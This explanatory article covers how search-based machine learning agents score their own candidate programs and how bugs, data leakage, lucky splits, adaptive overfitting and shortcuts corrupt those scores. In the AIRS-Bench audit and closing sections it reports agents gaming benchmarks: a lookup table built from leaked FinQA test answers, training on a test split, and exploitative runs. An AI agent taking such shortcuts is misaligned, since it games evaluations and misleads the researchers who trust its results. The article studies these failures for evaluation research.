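# Bugs and Corrupted Validation Scores in Search-Based Machine Learning Agents

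## How does a search-based machine learning agent score its own work?

A search-based machine learning agent is an AI system that builds predictive models by trial and error. A large language model writes complete programs, called candidates. Each candidate trains a model, reports how well the model did and writes out predictions. The system runs each candidate and records its score, and the scores determine which candidates the language model revises next. A day's run can produce from a handful to several hundred candidates, and at the end the agent submits the predictions of the one with the best score.

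In many search-based machine learning agents, each candidate's own code computes its validation score, with no outside check. A coding mistake can therefore give a poor or ordinary model an excellent score, and the agent will then favour that model and build further candidates from it.

### Training, validation and test data

A model learns from labelled examples, which are examples paired with the right answer. Its score on those same examples is a poor guide to its quality, because a flexible model can memorise them. Practitioners therefore split their labelled data into three separate sets. They train models on the training data, compare them on the validation data to pick one, and use the test data to estimate how well the chosen model will do on new cases. They need the test data because, when many models are compared, the one with the best validation score usually owes some of its lead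 to luck.

A single validation split leaves fewer examples for training, and the score depends on which examples land in it. In 5-fold cross-validation, the programmer splits the labelled data into five equal parts, called folds, and trains five models. Each model learns from four folds and predicts the remaining one, so every example is used once for validation. The final score is the average of the five models' scores. This method requires five rounds of training and more bookkeeping, because the script has to keep each fold out of the training data for the model that predicts it and match every prediction to the right label.

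For tasks where a model assigns probabilities to possible answers, a common score is log-loss:

$$\text{log-loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i$$

Here $N$ is the number of examples and $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the correct answer for example $i$. Lower scores are better, and a model that is always certain and always right scores 0. A probability of 0.5 on the correct answer adds 0.69 to the sum and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6, so confident errors raise the score sharply.

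In one contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, entrants predict whether a human judge preferred the first of two chatbot answers, preferred the second, or called a tie. Entries are scored by log-loss, where 0 is perfect. A model that gives all three outcomes equal probability scores $\ln 3$, or about 1.099. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) lists a do-nothing score of 1.096 and a gold-medal threshold of 0.98392, at 13th place among 1,688 teams. Gold thus required closing only about a tenth of the gap between the do-nothing score and 0. A log-loss of 0.984 means the model gave the correct answer a probability of about 37% (as a geometric mean), compared with 33% for an even guess. A validation log-loss close to 0 on this task would almost certainly come from a fault in the measurement.

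### Kaggle competitions and MLE-bench

In a Kaggle competition, the organiser publishes labelled training data and test inputs whose labels stay secret. Teams submit predictions, and Kaggle scores them and ranks the teams on a leaderboard, with bronze, silver and gold medals for the top places. Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) turned 75 past competitions into *MLE-bench*, a benchmark for AI agents. Kaggle often keeps the test labels private after a competition ends, so in those cases the researchers made new test sets from the public training data, usually a tenth of it. An agent has 24 hours to produce a file of predictions for the test set, and the benchmark's grading code places the result on the original human leaderboard.

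Human entrants can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard. Agents in MLE-bench can query a validation server any number of times, but it only checks whether the submission file's format is valid and does not return a score. Until the run ends, an agent therefore has to estimate the quality of its work from the labelled data it has.

The benchmark's main measure is the medal rate, the share of runs whose test score would have won at least bronze. Bronze requires a place in the top 40% in competitions with fewer than 250 teams, the top 100 with 250 to 999 teams, and the top 10% with 1,000 or more. The best agent that Chan and colleagues tested in 2024 reached 16.9%. By August 2026, a team at Huawei had reported 70.22% in *ScienceFlow* (2026). In November, *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reported 70.7% within the standard 24 hours and 76.0%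 within 48.

A medal is all or nothing, which hides a good deal. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, prefer percentile rank, the agent's position on the human leaderboard:

$$P = \frac{N-R}{N-1}\times 100$$

In this formula, $N$ is the number of entries and $R$ is the agent's rank, with 1 as the best. First place scores 100, last place scores 0, and 13th among 1,688 scores 99.3. The choice of measure can change a conclusion. In *MLE-World* (2026), one method led another by 9.8 points in gold medal rate but trailed it by 4.4 points in mean percentile. On nine tasks, no one won a medal. A weakness of percentile rank is that small differences in score can change it a lot when human scores are close together. On an English text task in the same paper, an accuracy of 0.964 ranked at the 6th percentile and 0.990 at the 47th.

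### One cycle of AIDE

The agent behind that first 16.9% was AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration), from the company Weco AI. In *AIDE*, Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) describe it as a search through the space of possible programs. AIDE stores every candidate script as a node in a tree, and a line from one node to another means that the second script is a revision of the first. In *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) later recast AIDE as one case of a general scheme, which defines a search algorithm by five parts, $(\mathcal{F}, \pi_{\text{sel}}, \mathcal{O}, \pi_{\text{op}}, \tau)$. In the table, $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of all possible candidates, $V_t$ is the set that exists at step $t$, $U_t$ is the subset that the search has picked to work on, and $2^A$, for any set $A$, is the set of all subsets of $A$.

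| Part | Symbol | What it does | AIDE's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness function | $\mathcal{F}:\mathcal{S}\to[0,1]$ | Estimates the quality of a candidate | Mean 5-fold cross-validation score; 0 for a failed candidate |
| Selection policy | $\pi_{\text{sel}}:2^{V_t}\to 2^{V_t}$ | Picks the candidates to work on | The best-scoring candidate, or a failed one to repair |
| Operator set | $\mathcal{O}=\{o_\ell:2^{\mathcal{S}}\to\mathcal{S}\}$ | Makes a new candidate from old ones | Draft, Improve and Debug, plus a Memory step that summarises past attempts |
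| Operator policy | $\pi_{\text{op}}:\mathcal{O}\times U_t\to\mathcal{O}$ | Sets the kind of step that comes next | A fixed rule |
| Termination rule | $\tau$ | Stops the search | A time limit or a cap on candidates |

Toledo and colleagues note that the range from 0 to 1 is a convenience, since many real scores have no upper bound. They also call fitness a proxy for performance on the hidden test set, which the search cannot access.

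A run begins with drafts, five by default in *AIDE ML*, Weco AI's open-source release. For each draft, the language model receives the task description and notes on earlier attempts, writes a plan of a few sentences, and then writes a single Python script that trains a model, evaluates it and saves predictions for the test inputs. AIDE runs the script and reads the outcome. Suppose one draft for the chatbot task crashes because two arrays have different shapes, while the best of the others prints a log-loss of 1.02. AIDE addresses the crash first. Its Debug operator gives the language model the broken code and the error message and asks for a repaired script that keeps the same basic approach.

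When no failed candidate is due for repair, the selection policy picks the script that scored 1.02. The Improve operator calls for exactly one change to it, perhaps a different optimiser or an extra input feature, so that any change in the score can be traced to it. The revised script runs and joins the tree with its own score. If it scores 1.01, it becomes the base for the next improvement, but if it scores 1.04, it stays in the tree and the search goes back to its parent. This continues until time runs out or the tree reaches its cap, which Chan and colleagues set at 500 candidates. AIDE then returns the candidate with the best validation score.

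### The path of the number

Jiang and colleagues write the score as $h(s)$, a function that assigns a number to any candidate $s$ independently of the rest of the search. In the running system, each script contains most of its own scoring procedure, although the notation suggests that all scripts share one. Toledo and colleagues state that in all of their agents, the operator that creates or changes a candidate also defines its fitness, and that no global fitness function exists.

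In the version by Toledo and colleagues, the prompt for a new draft requires a self-contained script that prints its 5-fold cross-validation score and saves its test predictions. The language model writes the whole script, including the split into folds, any data preparation, the metric calculation and the line that prints the score. The prompt also calls for an evaluation consistent with earlier candidates, but the language model may not comply. The instructions for Debug call for 5-fold cross-validation only "if suitable". AIDE's original prompt instructs the language model to propose a reasonable metric and print its value on a held-out validation set. Two candidates in one tree can therefore be scored by different procedures, and the search still ranks them against each other.

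The system next runs the script and records its output, any error message and the running time. Because scripts print their results in many formats, the system calls a language model again to read the output. Toledo and colleagues use GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, to fill in a fixed form with whether the run succeeded, a short summary and the validation metric. The Weco AI release also uses GPT-4o by default, and its form adds a field for whether lower values of the metric are better. The system then uses the metric on the form as the candidate's fitness.

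This score is self-reported because the code under evaluation computes and prints it. The reader can copy the number correctly and still pass on a wrong value, because nobody recalculates it from the model's predictions and the true labels. The same script also produces the file of test predictions. The search uses only the printed score and the benchmark grades only the file, so a mistake that affects only one of them goes undetected during the run.

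### What counts as a bug

AIDE does have a category for faulty candidates. It marks a candidate as buggy if at least one of these conditions holds:

- the script raised an error that stopped it;
- the language model that reads the output flagged a bug;
- the reader returned no usable number.

A buggy candidate receives the worst possible score, so only the Debug operator will work on it. Every other candidate counts as valid. AIDE's only check on the score itself is that it must be a decimal number. It does not compare the score with a plausible range, so a log-loss of 0.0 on the chatbot task would pass.

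"Buggy" has a much narrower meaning here than in everyday use. A silent bug is a coding mistake that raises no error, so the program finishes and reports a number. By definition, it doesn't meet the first or third condition. It could meet the second, because the reader sees the source code as well as the output and might notice a faulty validation procedure. However, AIDE instructs the reader to set the flag based on whether the output log shows a failed execution or a bug, and the log of a silent bug looks like the log of a successful run.

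More recent systems use similar criteria. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives a candidate a reward of −1 if its run fails or yields no valid metric, 1 if it runs without beating the best score on its branch, and 2 if it sets a new best. A candidate also receives a 2 if a silent bug inflates its score enough to set a new best.

Failures that the system can recognise also waste compute, but they show up in the records. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) describes a rainfall prediction run in which an outdated argument to a software library kept causing the same error, and only 2 of 74 candidates were valid. With a component that recorded the error and banned the pattern, 31 of 39 candidates were valid and the score on unseen data rose from 0.8748 to 0.9515. A silent bug can't be repaired this way because the system has no error to record.

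### Search strategies and scoring in current systems

Agents differ in how they choose the next candidate to revise. Greedy search always revises the current best. Toledo and colleagues class AIDE as greedy, whereas *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026) classes it as tree search. Both labels fit, since AIDE stores its candidates in a tree and selects from them greedily. Autoresearch, a simpler greedy agent, keeps a change only if the validation metric strictly improves. In *FML-bench*'s tests, its mean normalised improvement was 0.192, compared with 0.193 for the best tree-search agent.

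Tree search also spends some effort on branches other than the current best. ML-Master, MARS and one of the agents by Toledo and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which weighs a branch's average result against how often the search has visited it. MLEvolve extends this method to a graph, so a new candidate can draw on several branches. Evolutionary search, used by FM-Agent, OpenEvolve and AIRA2, keeps a population of candidates, gives the fitter ones a better chance of becoming parents, and can merge two parents through crossover.

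The source of the score is a separate design choice. AIDE and the 2025 agents by Toledo and colleagues rely on self-reported scores under every search strategy they use. AIRA2 computes fitness outside the agent's code, under a protocol called Hidden Consistent Evaluation. Chen and colleagues likewise moved validation into a separate grading service that holds the labels, to prevent answers from leaking and keep the agent from manipulating its own grades. Du and colleagues kept the older arrangement, in which the system parses the metric from each candidate's output, and reported a medal rate of 65.3% in 12 hours. Self-reported scores were therefore still guiding one of the strongest agents on the benchmark as of June 2026.

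## How did one coding mistake produce a perfect validation score?

In an appendix, *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan et al.) shows part of a program that an AI agent wrote for Kaggle's LMSYS Chatbot Arena contest. The program reported a cross-validation log-loss of exactly 0.0, a perfect score, so the search treated it as its best candidate. The cause was a mismatch between labels stored as text and labels stored as numbers. Two lines of code produced the mismatch, and each looks reasonable on its own.

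### Text labels where the agent expected numbers

The contest's training data has one row for each comparison of two chatbot answers. Three columns record the result, with a 1 in the column for what happened and a 0 in the other two. The agent began by listing those columns:

```python
target_cols = ["winner_model_a", "winner_model_b", "winner_tie"]
```

It then collapsed the three columns into a single label per row:

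```python
train_labels = train_df[target_cols].idxmax(axis=1).values
```

Here `train_df` is a table in pandas, a Python library for tabular data. The method `idxmax` with `axis=1` finds the largest value in each row and returns the name of its column, so a row in which the second chatbot won becomes the text `'winner_model_b'`. The agent's comment beside this line gives the result as "0, 1, 2", which are the positions of the columns. The agent may have confused `idxmax` with `argmax`, which does return positions. The comment suggests an honest mistake, and Hambardzumyan and colleagues discuss implementation bugs like this one separately from agents that game their own metrics.

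The labels are still correct at this point. They are text, and a script that used text labels throughout would have worked. The fault appears when the agent scores its predictions:

```python
loss = log_loss(train_labels[val_idx], val_pred, labels=[0, 1, 2])
```

The `log_loss` function in scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, takes the true labels for the validation examples, the predicted probabilities (one column per outcome) and a list of all the classes. The agent listed the classes as 0, 1 and 2, but none of these values appears in the true labels.

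### How every term became zero

To compute log-loss, scikit-learn first converts the true labels into a table $Y$ with one row per example and one column per class. The entry $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if example $i$ belongs to class $k$, and 0 otherwise. With $P_{ik}$ as the predicted probability of class $k$ for example $i$, the loss is:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k} Y_{ik}\ln P_{ik}$$

The single 1 in each row of $Y$ selects the probability the model gave to the correct answer, so the formula matches the usual definition of log-loss as long as every row contains a 1.

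An older version of the function, preserved in scikit-learn's *Source code for sklearn.metrics._classification*, builds $Y$ with `LabelBinarizer`. When the caller supplies a list of classes, `LabelBinarizer` makes one column for each, so here the columns stand for 0, 1 and 2. The code in scikit-learn's *sklearn/preprocessing/_label.py* writes a 1 for each true label that appears in the list. It skips any other label without an error, which leaves that example's row filled with zeros. Neither `'winner_model_b'` nor the other two names equal 0, 1 or 2, so all of $Y$ is zero, and each logarithm in the formula is multiplied by 0.

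Hambardzumyan and colleagues demonstrate this with three rows, whose true labels are B, A and B. They give every row the same arbitrary predictions: 0.3 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.4 for a tie. The table that the function should have built and the one that it did build are:

$$Y_{\text{correct}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1&0\\1&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad Y_{\text{actual}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

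With the correct table, each row contributes $-\ln 0.3$, or about 1.204, and the average is also 1.204. That is worse than the 1.099 of an even guess, because the largest share of the probability went to ties and none of the three rows is a tie. With the actual table, the average is 0. Other predictions for the same three rows give the same result:

| Prediction for A, B and tie | Correct log-loss | Reported log-loss |
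|---|---|---|
| 0.45, 0.45, 0.10 | 0.799 | 0 |
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1.099 | 0 |
| 0.30, 0.30, 0.40 | 1.204 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | about 36 | 0 |

The last row shows a model that is certain of a tie and always wrong. Its correct loss would be infinite, but the function moves probabilities of 0 and 1 slightly inwards, according to scikit-learn's *log_loss* documentation. In standard double precision it moves them by about $2.2\times10^{-16}$, which caps the loss at about 36.

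Because of this adjustment, a flawless model does not score exactly 0 either. Its loss is a few times $10^{-16}$, so the test for perfect predictions that jeremiedbb (2024) added to the library in *MAINT Clean up deprecations for 1.5* required only a result close to 0. The agent's 0.0 could therefore be lower than the score of a model that was always certain and always right, although the two look identical when rounded to a few decimals.

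Cross-validation offered no protection, because this mistake returns 0 for every fold and the average of several zeros is 0.

### Why nothing crashed

When Python checks whether text equals a number, it returns false rather than raising an error. The search for matching labels therefore ran normally and found none.

The older `log_loss` checked that there were as many predictions as true labels, that the list of classes had at least two entries, and that the number of classes equalled the number of probability columns. It also warned the user if the probabilities in a row did not add up to 1. The agent's call, with three classes and three columns, passed all of these checks, but the function did not check whether the true labels belonged to the declared classes.

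Other scikit-learn metrics are stricter. According to *sklearn/metrics/_classification.py*, the accuracy function takes two lists of labels and raises an error if one contains text and the other contains integers. `log_loss` can't make the same check because its second input holds probabilities, which are numbers whatever the type of the true labels. The function for a confusion matrix, a table that counts each kind of error, also accepts a list of classes. It raises an error if none of them occurs in the true labels, so the same mistake there would have stopped the script.

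The agent would have avoided the problem by leaving out `labels=[0, 1, 2]`. Without that argument, `log_loss` takes the classes from the true labels and sorts them alphabetically as `winner_model_a`, `winner_model_b`, `winner_tie`, which matches the order in the agent's own list. If the probability columns followed that order too, the score would have been correct.

Still, declaring the classes is good practice, because a small validation set may lack one of them. The three-row example has no ties, so the same call without the `labels` argument fails with an error that there are two classes but three columns. Passing `labels=target_cols` would have handled both situations.

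The script finished with a normal decimal number and no error message in its output, so an agent like AIDE would have counted the candidate as valid.

### The change in scikit-learn 1.7.0

The check was already missing in scikit-learn 0.23.2, released in 2020, whose code is preserved in Debian's *Metrics to assess performance on classification task given class prediction*. The project fixed this in version 1.7.0, in June 2025. According to the release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.7* (2025), `log_loss` now raises a `ValueError` if the true labels include a value that is missing from the declared classes. The fix was part of a larger contribution that extended another metric, the Brier score, to problems with more than two classes.

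In version 1.7.0 or later, the agent's script would stop at the scoring line with a message listing the unmatched labels and the classes supplied. A search-based agent would then record a failed candidate and pass the message to its Debug operator. The mistake would lead to one failed run and probably a short repair.

The new check also catches partial mismatches, which are harder for a person to notice because they produce scores far more believable than 0.0. If some of the true labels have a stray capital letter and match no declared class, the older versions add nothing to the sum for those examples but still count them in $N$. When a fraction $r$ of the labels match, the reported loss is $r$ times the average loss on the matching examples. A model that gives all three classes equal probability on the chatbot task would then score $r\ln 3$, which is below the gold threshold of 0.98392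 when $r$ is under 0.896. A fault in about 10.4% of the labels would therefore be enough for a model that had learned nothing to reach the gold threshold.

The fix helps only where someone has installed it. The appendix to *AIRA2*, published in March 2026, shows the faulty call returning 0.0, so that code must have run on a release older than 1.7.0. Research agents usually work inside containers, which are isolated software environments with libraries already installed. An old version can stay in use there until someone rebuilds the container or the agent upgrades the library.

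Even in the newest version as of August 2026, `LabelBinarizer` still turned an unknown label into a row of zeros without an error, because the developers had added the new check to the metrics code. An agent that builds the table $Y$ with this tool and writes its own log-loss formula can still make a similar mistake and get a perfect score of 0.

Column order can also corrupt the score. The current code assumes that the probability columns follow the alphabetical order of the class names. If the caller declares the classes in a different order, the function issues a warning but still uses the alphabetical one. For example, if an agent orders its columns tie, A, B and declares the classes to match, the function treats the tie column as A, the A column as B and the B column as a tie. A good model that gives 0.8 to the correct answer and 0.1 to each of the others should score $-\ln 0.8$, or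 0.223. Instead it scores $-\ln 0.1$, or 2.303, which is much worse than an even guess. If the agent uses numbers for the classes and assigns them inconsistently, the function gives no warning, because 0, 1 and 2 are all valid labels in the expected order.

### What the score reveals about the model

The bug would have given a very good model the same 0.0 as a useless one. The faulty line compares the model's finished predictions with a table of zeros, and it does not change those predictions or the file that the benchmark grades. Hambardzumyan and colleagues call the model behind the 0.0 "unremarkable" and write that its test performance would be "no better than chance", but neither description follows from the bug.

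Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of new evidence on the odds of a claim, makes the point exact:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{good}\mid \text{score}=0)}{\Pr(\text{bad}\mid \text{score}=0)}=\frac{\Pr(\text{score}=0\mid \text{good})}{\Pr(\text{score}=0\mid \text{bad})}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{good})}{\Pr(\text{bad})}$$

For a script with this bug, both probabilities in the middle fraction are 1, so the fraction is 1 and seeing the score doesn't change the odds that the model is good. The best estimate of the model's quality is therefore the expected quality of a typical candidate by the same agent at that stage of the search. On this task, many trained models probably score between the 1.099 of an even guess and the 0.984 needed for gold. "Unremarkable" is thus a sensible guess, but it is based on knowledge of typical candidates rather than on this model's validation score.

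The stronger claim that the model was "no better than chance" would also require a fault in the training. This could have happened if the script had also used the table of zeros as the target for training a neural network with log-loss. The training loss would then have been 0 from the start, so the network would have received no signal about which answers were right, and its predictions would have stayed close to random. The published lines of code show no sign of this. If the script passed the text labels directly to one of scikit-learn's own classifiers, training would have worked normally, because those classifiers accept text labels.

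A test score would show how well this candidate really performed, but Hambardzumyan and colleagues do not give one, and the chatbot contest is not among the 30 competitions for which they list results. Their example shows that the search favored this model for a reason unrelated to its quality. The harm this did depends on how good the rejected candidates were.

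## What else can make a validation score misleading?

The mismatched labels in the chatbot script were an error in computing the metric. Five other faults can make a validation score misleading: errors in extracting the score from a program's output, data leakage, lucky data splits, adaptive overfitting, and shortcuts that raise the score without solving the task. These faults need different remedies. For instance, a second run may expose a lucky split, but the chatbot script would print 0.0 no matter how many times the system ran it.

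### Errors in computing and extracting the score

A mistake in computing the metric can produce a believable score as easily as a perfect one. Suppose a candidate predicts house prices and, as is common, trains on their logarithms. If it computes the average error before converting its predictions back to dollars, it might report 0.1 where other candidates report 20,000. A search that selects for lower error will rank it first.

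A bug-free script can also use the wrong metric, because AIDE's original prompt lets the language model choose it. Roth (2026) found in *Which Leakage Types Matter?* that the choice of metric changed the ranking of models on 31% of 2,047 tabular datasets. Two bug-free candidates can therefore end up in the wrong order if they use different metrics.

Extraction errors happen after the script has run, when a language model reads the output and records the score. Suppose a script prints five fold scores of 0.81, 0.79, 0.88, 0.80 and 0.77, followed by their average of 0.81. If the language model picks the best fold, the search records 0.88. The language model could also mistake a training score for a validation score, or record that higher is better for a metric where lower is better, in which case a log-loss of 3.2 would rank above one of 1.02.

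Hambardzumyan and colleagues write that brittle parsing of output often leads to missing or wrong scores. A missing score does limited harm, because AIDE marks the candidate as buggy and may repair it, but a wrong score enters the search like any other. Extraction errors are easy to confirm, since the correct number is still in the log.

### Data leakage

Data leakage occurs when training or prediction uses information that would not be available for new data. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022) gives an example in a few lines of code. The script generates random data, so no model should get more than about half of the answers right. It then selects the most promising features using the whole dataset, including the test rows. The final model has a measured accuracy of 0.76.

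Among thousands of random features, a few will match the labels by chance. With $p$ random features and $n$ rows, the strongest correlation between any feature and the labels is roughly

$$r_{\max}\approx\sqrt{\frac{2\ln p}{n}}$$

With 10,000 random features and 100 rows, the strongest chance correlation between a feature and the label is about 0.4. If the script selects features using only the training rows, these correlations don't hold on the test rows, and accuracy there is about 0.5. If it also uses the test rows to select features, the correlations hold there too and inflate the accuracy. This mistake is easy to miss because the metric code is correct and the model never trains on a test row.

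Leaks take other forms as well. Copies of the same row can end up in both the training and validation sets. A random split of time-ordered data lets a model train on Thursday's data to predict Wednesday's. A hospital dataset may include a variable that staff recorded only after the outcome. Some leaks come with the task, so even an agent that writes flawless code can inherit them. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) examined 30 MLE-bench competitions and identified four whose setup could make the task impossible or allow cheating.

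People made these mistakes long before agents did. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) gathered 20 papers from 17 fields that documented errors in their own field's research. All 20 reported leakage, and the errors affected 329 papers in total. By mid-2024, a continuing version of the survey counted 648 affected papers in 30 fields, according to Roth. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* found that leakage was pervasive in public notebooks too. Language models learn to program partly from public code, so they probably make the same mistakes.

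Roth measured how much different leaks inflate a score. He ran each workflow twice with the same dataset, folds and random seed, once correctly and once with a single planted fault. The difference between the two scores is the effect of that fault. He measured it in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

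| Planted fault | Average rise in AUC |
|---|---|
| Fitting a scaler, encoder or similar step on all the data | Under 0.005 |
| Using the test data to decide when to stop training | 0.008 |
| Picking the best of several algorithms on the test data | 0.013 |
| Selecting features on all the data, with more than one feature per ten rows | 0.018 |
| Splitting time-ordered data at random, where the data really change over time | 0.023 |
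| Picking the best of several model configurations on the test data | 0.040 |
| Picking the best of ten random seeds | 0.045 |
| Duplicating rows so that models can memorise them, at extreme settings | Over 0.07 |

Scaling the data before splitting it made almost no difference, although standard references stress this leak most. Using the test data to pick the best configuration or seed had a much larger effect, raising the score on 92% of datasets. Roth estimates that, at typical dataset sizes, about 90% of this effect came from exploiting noise. Duplicated rows did the most harm with models that can memorise single examples. When a tenth of the rows were duplicates, the standardised effect was three times as large for decision trees as for naive Bayes, a much simpler model.

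These figures measure the effect of a leak that is already present. The 92% is the share of datasets on which a planted fault raised the score, and it doesn't measure how often people or agents make that mistake. The datasets are all tables with two classes and a median of about 1,900 rows, while many MLE-bench tasks use images or text. Roth leaves open whether the results extend to such data.

### Lucky splits and adaptive overfitting

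Picking the best of ten seeds inflates the score even though no single run contains a mistake. Any score from a limited number of examples is partly luck. For a model with true accuracy $a$ and $n$ independent validation examples, the typical size of the chance error is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

With an accuracy of 0.80 and 1,000 validation examples, the standard error is about 0.013, so two equally good models can easily score two percentage points apart. When each candidate draws its own split, some also get easier validation examples than others. Hambardzumyan and colleagues note that this variance lets inferior candidates survive selection because of a favourable seed.

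More data reduces the problem, and in Roth's experiments the advantage from picking seeds had disappeared by 5,000 rows. Roth also found that the error bars practitioners usually attach to cross-validation scores are unreliable. Intervals with a nominal coverage of 95% had an actual coverage of only 55%.

Adaptive overfitting occurs when repeatedly choosing candidates on the same validation set produces gains that do not carry over to new data. It can happen even when every candidate faces the same examples. An appendix to *cua-speedrun* (2026) contains a clear case. To estimate an AI model's score on 107 computer-use tasks by running only 32 of them, *cua-speedrun* asked a coding agent to find a good method for choosing the 32 and predicting the full score. The agent had results from six models. *cua-speedrun* validated each method by fitting it on five of these models and measuring its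 error on the one left out, repeating this for all six. It kept a seventh model's results out of the search.

Over 34 candidate methods, the validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. But the error on the seventh model, which was not available to the search, rose from 3.90 to 4.00, so the search had made no progress on the real problem.

This can happen even if no individual candidate has a bug or a leak. There are more than $10^{27}$ ways to choose 32 tasks from 107, and six models provide very little data to tell a sound choice from a coincidence, so a search that keeps whatever lowers the error will find coincidences. This example is extreme because most machine learning tasks have far more than six validation cases. Agents on ordinary Kaggle data should overfit much more slowly.

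### Shortcuts and the AIRS-Bench audit

A shortcut raises the score without solving the task. The best-documented examples in search-based agents come from AIRS-Bench, which has 20 tasks from recent machine learning research. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on each task three times, for about 72 hours on eight GPUs. The agent beat the best published result on 11 tasks. The researchers then audited all the solution code by hand and found that only six of the 11 wins used clean methods.

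Four of the clean wins were on QM9, a dataset of small molecules, where the agent trained its models from scratch and improved on the published results by 8% to 29%. The fifth was a rideshare forecast, which the agent improved by 10% using an ensemble of eight neural networks. The sixth was on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, where accuracy rose from 0.854 to 0.904. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe the techniques as typical of Kaggle competitions and say they involve no fundamental advance in model design.

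The other five wins vary widely in seriousness. The worst was on FinQA, a dataset of numerical questions about companies' financial reports. The agent downloaded the dataset's original public repository, extracted the correct answers from the development and test files, and built a lookup table that matched test questions to their answers. It also trained a language model, but used it only for questions that had no match in the table. The agent scored a perfect 1.0, compared with a published best of 0.78.

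On the Winograd Schema Challenge, another pronoun task, the agent downloaded the source benchmark's validation split in all three winning runs and used it as extra training data. AIRS-Bench uses that split as its test set, so the agent had trained on the test answers.

Every run on APPS, a collection of programming problems, used Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a code model from Alibaba. The model's training data probably included APPS or similar problems, and it may have memorised some solutions. Hambardzumyan and colleagues consider this an unfair advantage, although they don't show that the model had seen the test problems.

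The last two wins were on SICK, a dataset of sentence pairs. One task is to decide whether the first sentence implies or contradicts the second, and the other is to rate how similar the two are. For both, the agent chose models that other researchers had already trained on large collections of similar sentence pairs. On the first task it could even keep the model's existing output layer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues acknowledge that no test answers leaked, but they object that the results owe more to the earlier training than to anything the agent did.

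Many practitioners would regard the SICK solutions as sensible engineering. Counting them as legitimate would raise the number of clean wins from six to eight of 11, but FinQA and the Winograd task would remain invalid under any reasonable standard. The paper's summary also incorrectly reports at least one concern on every winning language or code task, since Winogrande is a language task and is among the six clean wins.

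The audit also raised concerns about some of the agent's unsuccessful attempts. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension task, the agent chose a model already trained on a larger version of the same dataset. On SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, it used a mathematics model whose training data probably overlapped with the benchmark, and reached 93.7% accuracy, just below the published 94.2%.

AIRA2 ran with the same configuration as on MLE-bench, including external scoring, but this did not prevent the FinQA lookup, because the answers were freely available online. The grader correctly marked every answer as right. RoboPhD's developers have also reported that a search in their system, which evolves AI agents for research, raised its score by exploiting a simulator.

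Some newer benchmarks therefore score agents externally and also inspect their work. In *Automating ML for Science* (2026), a separate evaluation agent computes every score on held-out test data, and an auditing agent reads the record of each run for signs of gaming. The researchers designed this protocol to prevent shortcuts they had seen agents take in a pilot study.

### Which remedies correct which faults

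The table below covers three remedies, each applied alone. Rerunning means running the same script again with a new random seed. Fresh data means applying the finished model to newly collected labelled examples, with the candidate's scoring code unchanged. External scoring means a separate program computes the score from the candidate's predictions and from labels the agent cannot see.

| Cause | Would rerunning the code correct it? | Would fresh data correct it? | Would external scoring correct it? |
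|---|---|---|---|
| Error in computing the metric | No | No, because the same faulty code scores the new data | Yes, if the external code is correct |
| Error in extracting the score | Sometimes, if the reader makes the error only occasionally | No | Yes, because the search no longer relies on printed output |
| Data leakage | No | Usually, unless the new data contain the same leak | Partly: the agent can't use the validation labels, but leaks already in the data remain |
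| Lucky split | Usually, if the new seed changes the split | Yes | Partly: all candidates face the same split, but it can still favour some of them |
| Adaptive overfitting | No | Yes, until the search starts choosing on the new data too | No, because the search can still overfit through the scores it receives |
| Shortcut | No | Usually, because stored answers don't cover new questions | Only if the shortcut lies in the agent's scoring code |

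Rerunning is the easiest of the three and corrects the least. It can also give false reassurance, because a metric bug or a leak will produce a similar score each time, and a stable score looks trustworthy. Combining the other two, by having an external program score each finished model on fresh data, would address most of the problems in the table. Leaks that recur in the new data, such as the hospital variable recorded after the outcome, would remain, as would flaws in the task itself, such as a simulator that rewards the wrong behaviour.

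In practice, fresh data are scarce, and each time the search uses held-out labelled examples to choose between candidates, those examples become less useful as a check.

### Accident and strategy

The six causes describe how a score went wrong, but not whether the language model intended it. If a script trains on its own validation rows, the model may have written a wrong index by mistake, or it may have included those rows to raise the score. The code and the inflated score could be identical in both cases. The search would then favour both scripts equally, because it uses only the score.

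For this reason, some researchers report effects but not intent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) compares coding agents over many repeated attempts at one task and describes what the delivered code did without making claims about intent. It also distinguishes breaking a task's data rules from contaminating the test. Some runs broke the rules, but no agent saw the holdout data, so the final test remained valid.

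A search procedure can select leaking variables without any intent or instruction to do so. *LeakBench* (2026) shows this in clinical data with plain forward selection, which keeps adding whichever variable most improves the score.

How an agent behaves under different instructions gives some evidence about its intent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* summarises earlier work that found 403 exploitative runs across 34 tasks and 13 agents. Stronger models exploited more, and an explicit instruction not to use the public labels mostly removed the behaviour. Such a ban would not have prevented the mix-up of text and numbers in the chatbot script, because the agent did not know it was making a mistake. When a ban does work, the model could evidently recognise the behaviour and avoid it. This does not prove that it meant to deceive anyone, since without the ban it may have considered the labels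 fair to use.

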